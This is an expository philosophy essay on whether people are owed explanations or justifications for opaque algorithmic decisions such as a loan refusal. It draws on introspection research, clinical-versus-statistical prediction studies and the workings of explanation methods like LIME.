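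The proof has a complete trace, so it is not a black box in the way a neural network is. It is still epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense to anyone who has not surveyed all its steps, which is practically everyone. Most people who believe the theorem because of the Coq proof rely on the checker, which makes them reliabilists about it. They also rely on a person having confirmed that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

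Proofs by machine-learning models separate verification from understanding even further. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. If Lean accepts a proof and the statement is the intended one, it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the model found the proof, because Lean's check doesn't rely on the model. A mathematician could use such a result before anyone understood the main idea behind it, if there is one. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so somebody has to read those arguments.

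Marta's bank cannot use this method, which works only when people can write down in full the definitions and axioms that determine whether a claim follows. No set of axioms entails that Marta will fail to repay 12,000 euros. The bank can therefore check its arithmetic with certainty, but it can test its prediction only by waiting to see whether borrowers like her repay.

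## Moral arguments about whether people are owed reasons

Suppose thorough testing has given Marta's bank good grounds for believing that she has a 23 percent chance of defaulting. She may still feel wronged if nobody will tell her why the figure is so high. Good evidence for the prediction doesn't settle whether the bank owes her an answer. Some philosophers think she has a right to an explanation, others deny it, and a few think she has a right to a justification instead.

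### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its makers kept it secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions with this kind of power over them.

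Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Anyone who proposes one must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the burden it imposes.

She calls the interest informed self-advocacy. People should be able to represent their interests to those who make the rules, as Marta might by objecting that counting a recent move is unfair to tenants. They should be able to plan around the rules, for example by working out how to qualify for a loan next year. They should also be able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes, such as counting a phone bill that belongs to a different Marta.

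She thinks this interest is weighty only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. She includes private firms that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life, such as credit. In such institutions, a few people make the rules and knowledge of how the rules work is scattered among many employees, so outsiders struggle to notice a mistake or an abuse. Computers can make this worse, but the problem can also arise without them. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge.

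Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation, but she doesn't ask for the calculation behind each decision or, usually, for the decision-maker's private motives. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to criticise the rule or show that someone has misapplied it. A causal explanation states the rule and what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards. For Marta, this would mean learning what tends to make borrowers repay, which she could use to become a safer borrower. If she learned only which inputs raise the score, she might game them, as Kroll's borrower does by wearing a borrowed suit.

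One objection to the claim that people are owed reasons is that they need only evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence, though no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people who heard that they had scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure or how well it did so, and therefore would not know that they had grounds for complaint.

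### What the explanations would cost

Vredenburgh considers the problem that simple explanations may leave out what people need, while detailed ones are hard to understand and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. She proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and provide experts, free of charge, to help people use the descriptions. She has in mind something like the caseworkers who used to tell welfare applicants in Indiana which document or signature was missing. After the state automated the process, applicants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. An expert who sees many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant could.

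Her best example of a useful high-level description comes from Australia, where the government used a program to detect benefit overpayments. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, when she claimed benefits. A year has 26 fortnights, so the program would assume she earned 1,000 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she had no income. (Vredenburgh mistakenly gives the number of fortnights as 24.) Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without learning more about how the program had handled their own case.

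But the Australian method can be explained in one sentence, unlike the 800 trees at Marta's bank. Vredenburgh suggests that an institution with such a model can build a simpler one that imitates it and use that to explain decisions. If the simpler model agrees with the trees about 95 of every 100 applicants, the other five will receive an explanation of a decision that the bank didn't make.

Vredenburgh accepts that some processes allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions, which may give people an illusion of understanding. She thinks the explanation required depends on the stakes. An institution that distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, may not use an opaque procedure if people cannot find out how to comply with its rules. When it distributes benefits, a vaguer explanation can be enough, provided that no applicants understand the rules much better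 than others. She notes that American law treats credit as an entitlement in this respect. Marta's bank might therefore have to give up its trees, and any accuracy it lost would count among the burdens of the right. Vredenburgh does not estimate those burdens, so her claim that they are tolerable is not yet established for cases like this one.

### Whether there is any such right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. They consider three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that people who hold power must justify its use in terms that others could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not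 the best way to get what people want from it.

Marta's case suggests a possible problem with each version. If she wants an explanation of her refusal so that she can find a mistake, seeing her file and having errors corrected may help her more. If she wants public reasons for every part of the decision, the bank can't supply them, because the only reason for the seven-month cut-off is that it fitted the old loans. If she wants to know that the whole system is fair, she may learn more from an independent audit than from an overview written by the bank.

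Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and natural science policy. For instance, a central bank may raise interest rates after using a model that few citizens could follow, and the increase could cost Marta more than the refusal did.

They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare these cases are, because nobody can count such mistakes in decisions that went unexplained. Rarity alone also doesn't rule out a right, since most people never face a criminal charge and everyone still has a right to a defence. This comparison helps Vredenburgh only if a wrongly refused loan is serious enough to justify the expense of providing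 explanations, and she and her critics would probably disagree about that.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable because they could help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals, and notice when a system is harming society. She worries that nobody may be able to provide the kind of explanation that would do this.

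She assumes that someone can at least partly explain a decision by naming a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Which one is worth naming depends on what the person wants to know. If a lender tells applicants that it refused them a mortgage because they had no long-term loan history, they learn what to change. But they may also want to know why loan history counts. The model might use it because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably less fair. To find out which, they need a reason explanation, an account of what motivated the choice of that factor.

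Taylor points out that it is unclear whether anyone can reliably find the difference makers in complex systems. This may be a problem for others, but Marta's bank can rerun its model with one detail changed. Taylor also doubts that asking an automated system for its reasons makes any more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. That is a fair objection to anyone who wants to know the model's motives, but Vredenburgh asks the institution for the reasons that support its rules, and a bank can have such reasons even if a model cannot.

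Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face and does not require proof that a particular man hates women. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, critics can object without knowing how it does so. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes explanations were meant to serve.

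Figures on who gets loans and who repays them can expose a biased system. But Marta can't learn from them how to qualify next year, and they won't show that the other Marta was wrongly refused over her phone bill, because one such mistake among thousands of applicants barely changes the averages.

People who care only about outcomes may also have reason to want explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions by the people who use it, as Hatherley and colleagues argued for medicine. He adds that mistakes are harder to correct if nobody knows why they happened. He admits that current explanation methods have done little to help people rely on AI appropriately. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no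 reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

### When explanations make decisions worse

Carissa Véliz, who criticised Durán and Jongsma's defence of black boxes in 2021, has since argued that the interest in self-advocacy is too weak to support a general right to explanation. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz say that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where decision-makers must discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. They find this trade-off in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems.

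A parking fine is not open-ended in this sense. The council decides where people may park, and a fine is correct if the driver broke the rule, so having to cite the rule doesn't make fines less accurate. Choosing a research scientist is open-ended, because an experienced interviewer may recognise promise in ways that she can't put into words or prove to a rejected candidate. If she can use only criteria that others can check, such as grades and years of experience, she may choose worse scientists.

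Lending falls in between. The bank knows it wants borrowers who repay, but it has to discover what predicts repayment, and its trees found patterns that no lending officer had thought of. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants who would repay, the bank wrongly refuses 50 using the trees and 60 using a readable scorecard. If the scorecard were required, ten more people would be refused a loan they deserved, but everyone the bank refused could check its reasons. Some people would accept that trade, and many more would if the difference were one applicant instead of ten. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much less accurate the readable model is, which varies by task.

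Cordasco and Véliz leave open that institutions sometimes owe people full explanations, but they think any such duty rests on legality, fairness or trust. These grounds would probably support narrower duties than Vredenburgh's. For example, a tax office may have to show that it acted within the law even if the taxpayer has no use for the information. An employer might owe an unsuccessful applicant very little unless there were signs of unfair treatment.

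### Public reason and legitimate power

Another argument for explanation is based on the power institutions hold, and it applies whether or not any individual would benefit from knowing more. According to the idea of public reason, institutions should be able to justify their rules and decisions by principles citizens share, without relying on controversial claims that some citizens could reasonably reject. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure applies this to AI, arguing that public institutions owe people justifications for decisions that affect their rights and opportunities, and that opaque systems make those justifications hard to give.

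The political philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar argument about legitimacy, holding that AI systems strengthen existing power relations and create new ones, and that good results are not enough to make power legitimate. Taylor describes his view as a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine whether others are using it legitimately and with proper authority. A benefits agency could make the right decision every time and still fail this test if citizens could not find out how it was using its power.

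This argument is strong for governments, but it supports a duty to the public more clearly than a duty to Marta. An institution might meet much of the public duty by publishing what its system is for, what data it uses, how often it makes mistakes and who approved it. Buijsman thinks these disclosures let people challenge a system as a whole but don't give them enough to challenge an individual decision.

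It is also less clear how public reason applies to private companies. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think public institutions should set out the rules for using an opaque model in a way that satisfies public reason. If a private firm uses a model to filter job applications, they say, people may instead want to know how the firm uses the output, whether the model ignores race and gender, and whether it performs similarly for different groups. Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from public justification because it requires less. The right she proposes entitles people to the relevant rule and some information about why it is appropriate, which need not amount to a sufficient reason that every citizen should accept.

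### People and machines

These arguments apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. If a bank manager turns Marta down and won't say why, she can plan or complain no better than if a model had made the decision. Some philosophers conclude that any right to explanation applies equally to decisions made by people and by machines. They add that no decision is purely automatic, since people chose the data, the design and, in Marta's case, the 20 percent limit, and she can demand reasons from those people.

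Holding people and machines to the same standard could mean raising it for people or lowering it for machines. Taylor observes that a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries and bank managers, and would mean overhauling banking, medicine, education and policing. These consequences mean the case for the right has to be very strong, though she doesn't think they refute it. Others argue that since human minds are opaque too, nobody should demand explanations from machines. Maclure answers that human officials work within institutions that make them give reasons and let others challenge those reasons, which partly compensates for the limits of any one mind.

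The moral standard can be the same even if people have to meet it in different ways. A manager can answer questions about a case. The bank can rerun its model with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a manager's decision. Finding a fault in the model is also more urgent, because it may affect 100,000 applicants where a bad manager would affect a few hundred.

### A right to justification

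In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by automated decisions should have a right to a justification, and that a right to an explanation is not what really matters to them. Their argument depends on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons.

They illustrate it with John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance the normative reasons favoured going to the doctor.

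Babic and his co-authors argue that post hoc explanation methods promise motivating reasons but don't provide them. The methods produce a simple approximation of a complex model, which doesn't show what actually led to the output. The approximation doesn't give a good normative reason either, because a technical procedure for approximating a model doesn't track what is morally relevant. They still favour models that people can read directly where these work, but doubt that such models can replace the large systems that handle images or text.

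Like London, they deny that trust requires understanding. They add that understanding can destroy trust. For example, patients would lose trust in an otherwise fair system for allocating organs if they learned that it reduced their chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

#### The appeal court

Their main analogy is with courts. When an American appeal court reviews a trial, it generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The judge may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, but the appeal court examines the reasons in her written opinion and does not try to discover what really moved her. Babic and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether her decision is justified. In a footnote they allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the judge took a bribe.

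#### The organ queue

They then imagine that an algorithm has put a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, people would have to reason morally, considering how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he might gain compared with others. People might also insist that his race or religion should never count, whatever the consequences.

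Suppose 100 patients are in the queue. Fifty are Black, in good health and aged 21 to 30, and fifty are White, in poor health and aged 51 to 60. The algorithm gives the first 50 places to the White patients, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justified, but they consider one possible defence, that a random process such as a coin flip determined the order. They think a lottery might be acceptable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open how much a justification should depend on the process and how much on the outcome.

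They conclude that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can readily understand it. This is a stronger standard than reliability alone, because someone also has to defend how the model's use distributes benefits and harms. They don't want to require institutions to justify every output, and they think such a requirement would be silly for high-frequency trading. It makes much more sense for decisions about scarce medical care. For cases in between, people might have to apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal.

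Other defenders of justifiability go further and argue that it serves every purpose people want transparency for. They point out that algorithms often use proxies, which are only correlated with the features that make a decision correct, so Marta could learn which proxies the trees used and still not know whether the bank was right to refuse her.

### Justifying one decision without knowing what drove it

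The argument of Babic and colleagues works well when someone can judge the result independently. If a machine gives a student's exam a failing mark, and two examiners mark the script again and agree, it doesn't matter how the machine reached its verdict. Doctors could similarly compare Tom's file with those of the patients above him.

It works less well for Marta. Nobody can tell from her file that her risk is 23 percent and not 17. The bank can show that applicants with scores like hers default about that often, and it can defend the 20 percent limit. This would justify a policy of refusing people with such scores, but it justifies refusing Marta only if nothing sets her case apart, and the wrong phone bill does. Huang and Grote apply "justification" only to the use of a model as a whole. They note that another philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees, holding that justifying an algorithmic decision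 requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision.

In some cases, whether a decision is justified also depends on what drove it. If Tom's race must never enter the calculation, a good medical reason for his low ranking isn't enough to justify it, because the algorithm might still have ranked him low because of his race. The exception for bribes raises the same difficulty, because an appeal court can usually ignore a judge's motives, but only on the assumption that she had no forbidden ones.

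The lottery defence is another example. If a fair lottery ordered the 100 patients, the chance of all 50 White patients coming first would be about 1 in 10^29. Anyone offering that defence would need very good evidence that the lottery took place. A reliable record of the draw might be enough, but that record is evidence of how the decision was made.

Forbidden considerations are easy to miss if people look at decisions one at a time. Suppose a bank in effect requires a credit score of 700 from one ethnic group and 640 from everyone else. It rejects a member of the first group who has a score of 670, and its letter gives 700 as the minimum. A cautious bank could defend that limit, so the letter seems reasonable by itself. Defenders of justifiability reply that regular audits would reveal the inconsistency without anyone looking inside the model. This is a good reply, but an audit would do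 so by showing that ethnicity affects the bank's decisions.

Babic and colleagues support the same point with the case of a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. The hospital has to know which is happening before it can justify the result.

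People can sometimes justify a decision without a complete account of what drove it, but they need evidence that no forbidden factor drove it. Audits can provide some of this evidence, as can rerunning the model with one detail changed, and neither requires a full reasoning trace.

A skilled writer may also be able to justify almost any decision after it is made. Suppose a model's decisions are right 90 percent of the time, and the writer can convincingly justify 95 percent of the right decisions and 60 percent of the wrong ones. After reading a convincing justification, people should be about 93 percent confident that the decision was right, barely more than before. If the writer could convincingly justify only 10 percent of the wrong decisions, their confidence should rise to about 99 percent.

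Babic and colleagues know that justifications can be false, and they worry about ones that merely placate people. They also think that, at least for now, people should do the moral reasoning themselves. Some other defenders of justifiability would let a second AI system write the justifications, because they think users could often detect its mistakes. Whether users could is an empirical question, and an important one, because a system that wrote equally fluent justifications for right and wrong decisions would help users very little.

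### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Even if the bank has a good justification for its policy, Marta may want it to reverse its decision about her. Huang and Grote distinguish this aim from recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time. They define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. The bank has to show that its model is reliable, but Marta has to find the error in her own case, so she needs information that a layperson can use.

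Counterfactual explanations suit recourse fairly well. If the bank tells Marta that it would have approved her loan with a card balance under 2,000 euros, she can pay off some of the debt and apply again. Such statements are easy to understand and easy to produce without examining the model's inner workings. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic about using them to contest decisions. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and that the information people need is often too complex or of the wrong kind for counterfactuals to convey.

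For example, the statement about Marta's card balance could be true, but it would direct her attention to her own debts when the real problem is another customer's phone bill. She might spend a year paying off her card without learning that the bank had confused the two of them.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test. Marta could then ask what would have happened if her file had contained no missed payments. If she learned that the bank would have lent to her, she would have strong grounds to demand that it reconsider, since she has never missed a payment. But she would have to suspect the error before she could ask the right question. It would be simpler to show her the data first and let her ask about anything that looked wrong.

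Marta might also accept every fact in her file but object to what the bank concluded from them. Buijsman argues that people cannot challenge the reasoning behind a decision unless they know what it was, and that they can't learn this from the data and the model's accuracy figures. Marta could argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse anyone, but she couldn't object to its use in her own case without knowing that it had counted against her.

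Buijsman proposes that organisations can still use opaque AI in supporting roles, as long as someone can explain the decision without referring to the system. They should avoid systems whose output is close to being the final decision, with a person merely checking it. At Marta's bank, a model could point out that the phone bill doesn't match her address, and a loan officer could assess the application herself. Marta could then ask the officer for reasons, though the answer would help Marta only if the officer knew her own reasons for the decision.

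## Experiments on how well people know their own reasons

If Marta's bank replaced its model with a loan officer, Marta could ask why the officer had rejected her application. The answer would be much less useful if the officer did not know the real reason. Psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced them, and some philosophers conclude that we should not hold machines to a standard that people fail to meet.

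### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accept that people should have a right to some explanation of automated decisions, but object to demands for an account of a system's inner workings. For example, a House of Lords committee said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that no judge could meet that standard, because a judge who lists the factors behind a sentence cannot say how her brain weighed them.

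Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A design-level explanation describes how the parts of something work together. An intentional explanation refers to beliefs and desires, as when someone says that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house. People accept that explanation without a description of Mary's neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machine decisions should likewise be explained at the level people use with each other. An insurer could tell a driver which factors counted against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if she had done at most 10 percent of her driving at night.

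Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues ran experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

### Stockings and job applicants

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

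The same article describes a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to Marta's case. Women read a file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each rating. The researchers could calculate the actual effects by comparing the ratings from women who had seen different files.

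The reported and actual effects matched closely for ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was −0.31 for how much the readers liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible they thought she would be.

Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their judgements using general ideas about what would plausibly cause them. This would explain why the reports about intelligence were accurate, since most people expect good credentials to make someone seem intelligent.

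These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Each correlation in the job study rests on only five details, so the low ones are imprecise. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the job study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. The stocking study could not show which shoppers were mistaken, because about a quarter of them would have picked the right-hand pair by chance.

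### Choice blindness

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to observe people giving reasons for choices they had not made. For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

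People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Counting everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. For example, a man might pick a blonde woman and then say he chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account a confabulation. Others praised a feature that only their original choice had, so their accounts sometimes included part of the real reason.

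Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then looked for subtler differences in new reports from 80 people, who noticed 27.5 percent of the swaps. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, they counted different types of word in 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones, used a computer method to compare their meanings, and found very few differences.

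People can also overlook changes to their answers on subjects that matter more to them than strangers' faces. In 2012 the Lund group used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers about moral issues, and 69 percent failed to notice at least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said they believed. Anna Sagana and colleagues at Maastricht University found in 2014 that some eyewitnesses also failed to notice when a researcher showed them a different face from the one they had identified.

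Later work has also found limits. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a computer version with 80 people, who accepted the swapped face 77 percent of the time. Two of the original researchers worked on the study, so it is not an independent replication. When the mouse pointer visibly veered towards the wrong face, people accepted that face only 27 percent of the time. When the pointer veered but the computer then showed the face they had wanted, they rejected it 59 percent of the time. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly from how the movement felt. Vogel and colleagues also say earlier studies found that the strength of a preference affects whether people notice a swap.

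### What the experiments leave open

The experiments show that a confident, detailed explanation can be wrong, and that neither the speaker nor the listener may be able to tell. They do not show that most explanations are wrong, because explanations of real choices can be accurate even though they sound like explanations of swapped ones.

People are also more likely to know their reasons when they have learned explicit rules. A 1971 review compared the weight that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave each factor with the weight their judgements implied. It found serious discrepancies, but also some agreement in almost all the studies. A loan officer who follows a written policy may similarly be right that she refused Marta because Marta had not lived at her address for long. An officer who goes by her impression of an applicant is more like the people choosing between faces.

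*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in another way, arguing that critics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair, even if she doesn't know why it appealed to her. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it would not help Marta much, because she wants to know what caused her refusal.

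Giving a reason can also affect what someone does next. If the officer says she refused Marta a loan because Marta had just moved, Marta can ask why a neighbour who moved the same week got one. The officer must then point to a difference between them, admit a mistake, or treat the next recent mover the same way. Her manager can hold her to the reason she gave and blame her if she ignores it. So that reason may govern her later decisions even if it did not cause the first one.

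There is a little experimental support for this. When Vogel and colleagues showed people some of the pairs again, those who had mistakenly rejected the face they wanted had 2.59 times lower odds of choosing it the second time. What people believed about their first choice apparently influenced their second. However, there was no clear effect after an ordinary swap, and the experiment did not test stated reasons.

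A letter that a separate program writes about the bank's model does not constrain the model in this way. The program can cite Marta's address as the reason against her, and the model can later approve someone who recently moved, unless someone at the bank checks.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have also compared how accurately people and formulas predict, which is a different question from whether people know their own reasons. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared predictions by clinicians or other experts with those from a statistical formula, for outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

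In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. In a 2006 review of predictions by mental-health professionals, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas were about 13 percent more accurate.

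These results strengthen the double-standard argument. If a hospital rejects a formula because nobody can explain it, the decision may go to a person who cannot fully explain her reasoning either and is slightly less accurate. But most of the formulas in these studies were simple enough for a clerk to work out on paper. The studies therefore support using a scorecard instead of a loan officer's impressions, but provide little evidence on whether a model with 800 trees is better than a scorecard.

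Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The phone bill in Marta's file is a fact of this kind, but an officer can correct for it only if she knows that the model counted the bill against Marta.

### The case for asking more of machines

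In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument of Zerilli and colleagues into two premises: first, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and second, that if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise because machines may be opaque in a different and more worrying way.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018 (they say 2017), killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, so the plane's software pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. That doesn't help anyone trying to prevent another crash. They need to know that the designers let the software rely on a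 single sensor.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design-level explanations sometimes matter for people too. For instance, a neurological disorder explains some patients' involuntary swearing better than a wish to insult someone does. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the brain's wiring, or easily change that wiring. Engineers can examine and change software, and they are responsible for its design. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should hold machines to a higher standard by default, though the burden of doing so may sometimes be too great. They add that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack.

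Their second argument concerns neural networks whose internal features match nothing people have a word for. They imagine an image classifier that recognises dogs partly by multiplying together various powers of the colour values of a few pixels. No ordinary belief about dogs matches that calculation, so an intentional explanation of the classifier would be at best an approximation that nobody could verify. A design-level description wouldn't tell most people why the classifier had misjudged a particular photograph either. Intentional explanation is less of a problem for Marta's bank, whose model uses inputs with ordinary meanings, such as a card balance.

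### Scale, strange errors and repeated tests

To the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court can too. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever decides. That answers the point about how many people are affected, but many copies of one system also make the same mistakes. Suppose officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants, independently of one another. Only 1 good applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If the banks share one model with the same error rate, 100 in 1,000 will be. The 737 Max had the same problem. Every plane carried the same software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first.

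Machines also make mistakes that no person would. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. People have long experience of tired, hurried and prejudiced officials and can guess when to ask for a second opinion, but they have much less idea of when a model will fail.

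Zerilli and colleagues argue that people need the threat of punishment only because they have motives that can lead them astray, and that machines have none. But the bank using the model does have motives, and if it can blame the model for every wrongful refusal, it has less reason to look for faults. Someone at the bank therefore has to answer for those refusals.

They also doubt that having to justify oneself to a committee improves decisions much. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer in which people let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier more readily if she gave an empty reason, that she had to make copies, than if she gave none. But when the stranger had 20 pages to copy instead of 5, an empty reason made no difference, while a real reason still helped. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when the favour was bigger.

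The last difference favours machines, because researchers can usually test people for hidden influences only as a group. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 invented CVs and found that those with typically White names received about 50 percent more replies than those with typically Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination, but it could not show whether a particular manager had rejected an applicant because of her name. The bank, by contrast, can rerun its model on 10,000 altered files overnight and see exactly which decisions change.

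### Lower demands on machines or higher demands on people

The psychological evidence suggests that a bank should not reject a model merely because nobody can fully explain how it reaches its decisions. Loan officers cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and the point is stronger if they predict less well than the model. But this comparison does not justify excusing the bank from tests and records it can easily produce, such as rerunning the model's decisions, even though an officer cannot rerun her own.

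There is a better case for asking more of people. The bank could have officers write down how much weight they give each factor, then compare those weights with the ones implied by their last few hundred decisions. If an officer says she ignores applicants' addresses but refuses recent movers twice as often as otherwise similar applicants, her manager should ask her about it. This check would show whether people should believe the reasons she usually gives, though not what she was thinking when she read Marta's file.

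## Mathematical results on what explanation methods can show

Most post hoc explanation methods work by rerunning the bank's model on altered versions of a case and summarising the results. Three common methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. With each, the bank can answer a precise question, though often a narrower one than the customer has in mind. Researchers have proved several theorems about how much these answers can establish.

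### LIME

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complex one near the case in question. A program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model f on each copy z, and gives each copy a weight w(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original. It then looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

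(sum over all copies z of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²) + (a penalty if g is complicated)

Usually g is linear. With one input, g(z) = a + bz, and the slope b is the explanation. If b is positive, raising the input a little raises the output.

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the case is x = 1. Copies at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81, 1 and 1.21, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 2 (leaving out the penalty). At x = −1, copies at −1.1, −1 and −0.9 give 1.21, 1 and 0.81, and the slope is −2. The model returns 1 in both cases, but the explanations give slopes with opposite signs. Both are correct for small changes. Extending the first line to x = −2, however, gives an output of about −5, while the model returns 4.

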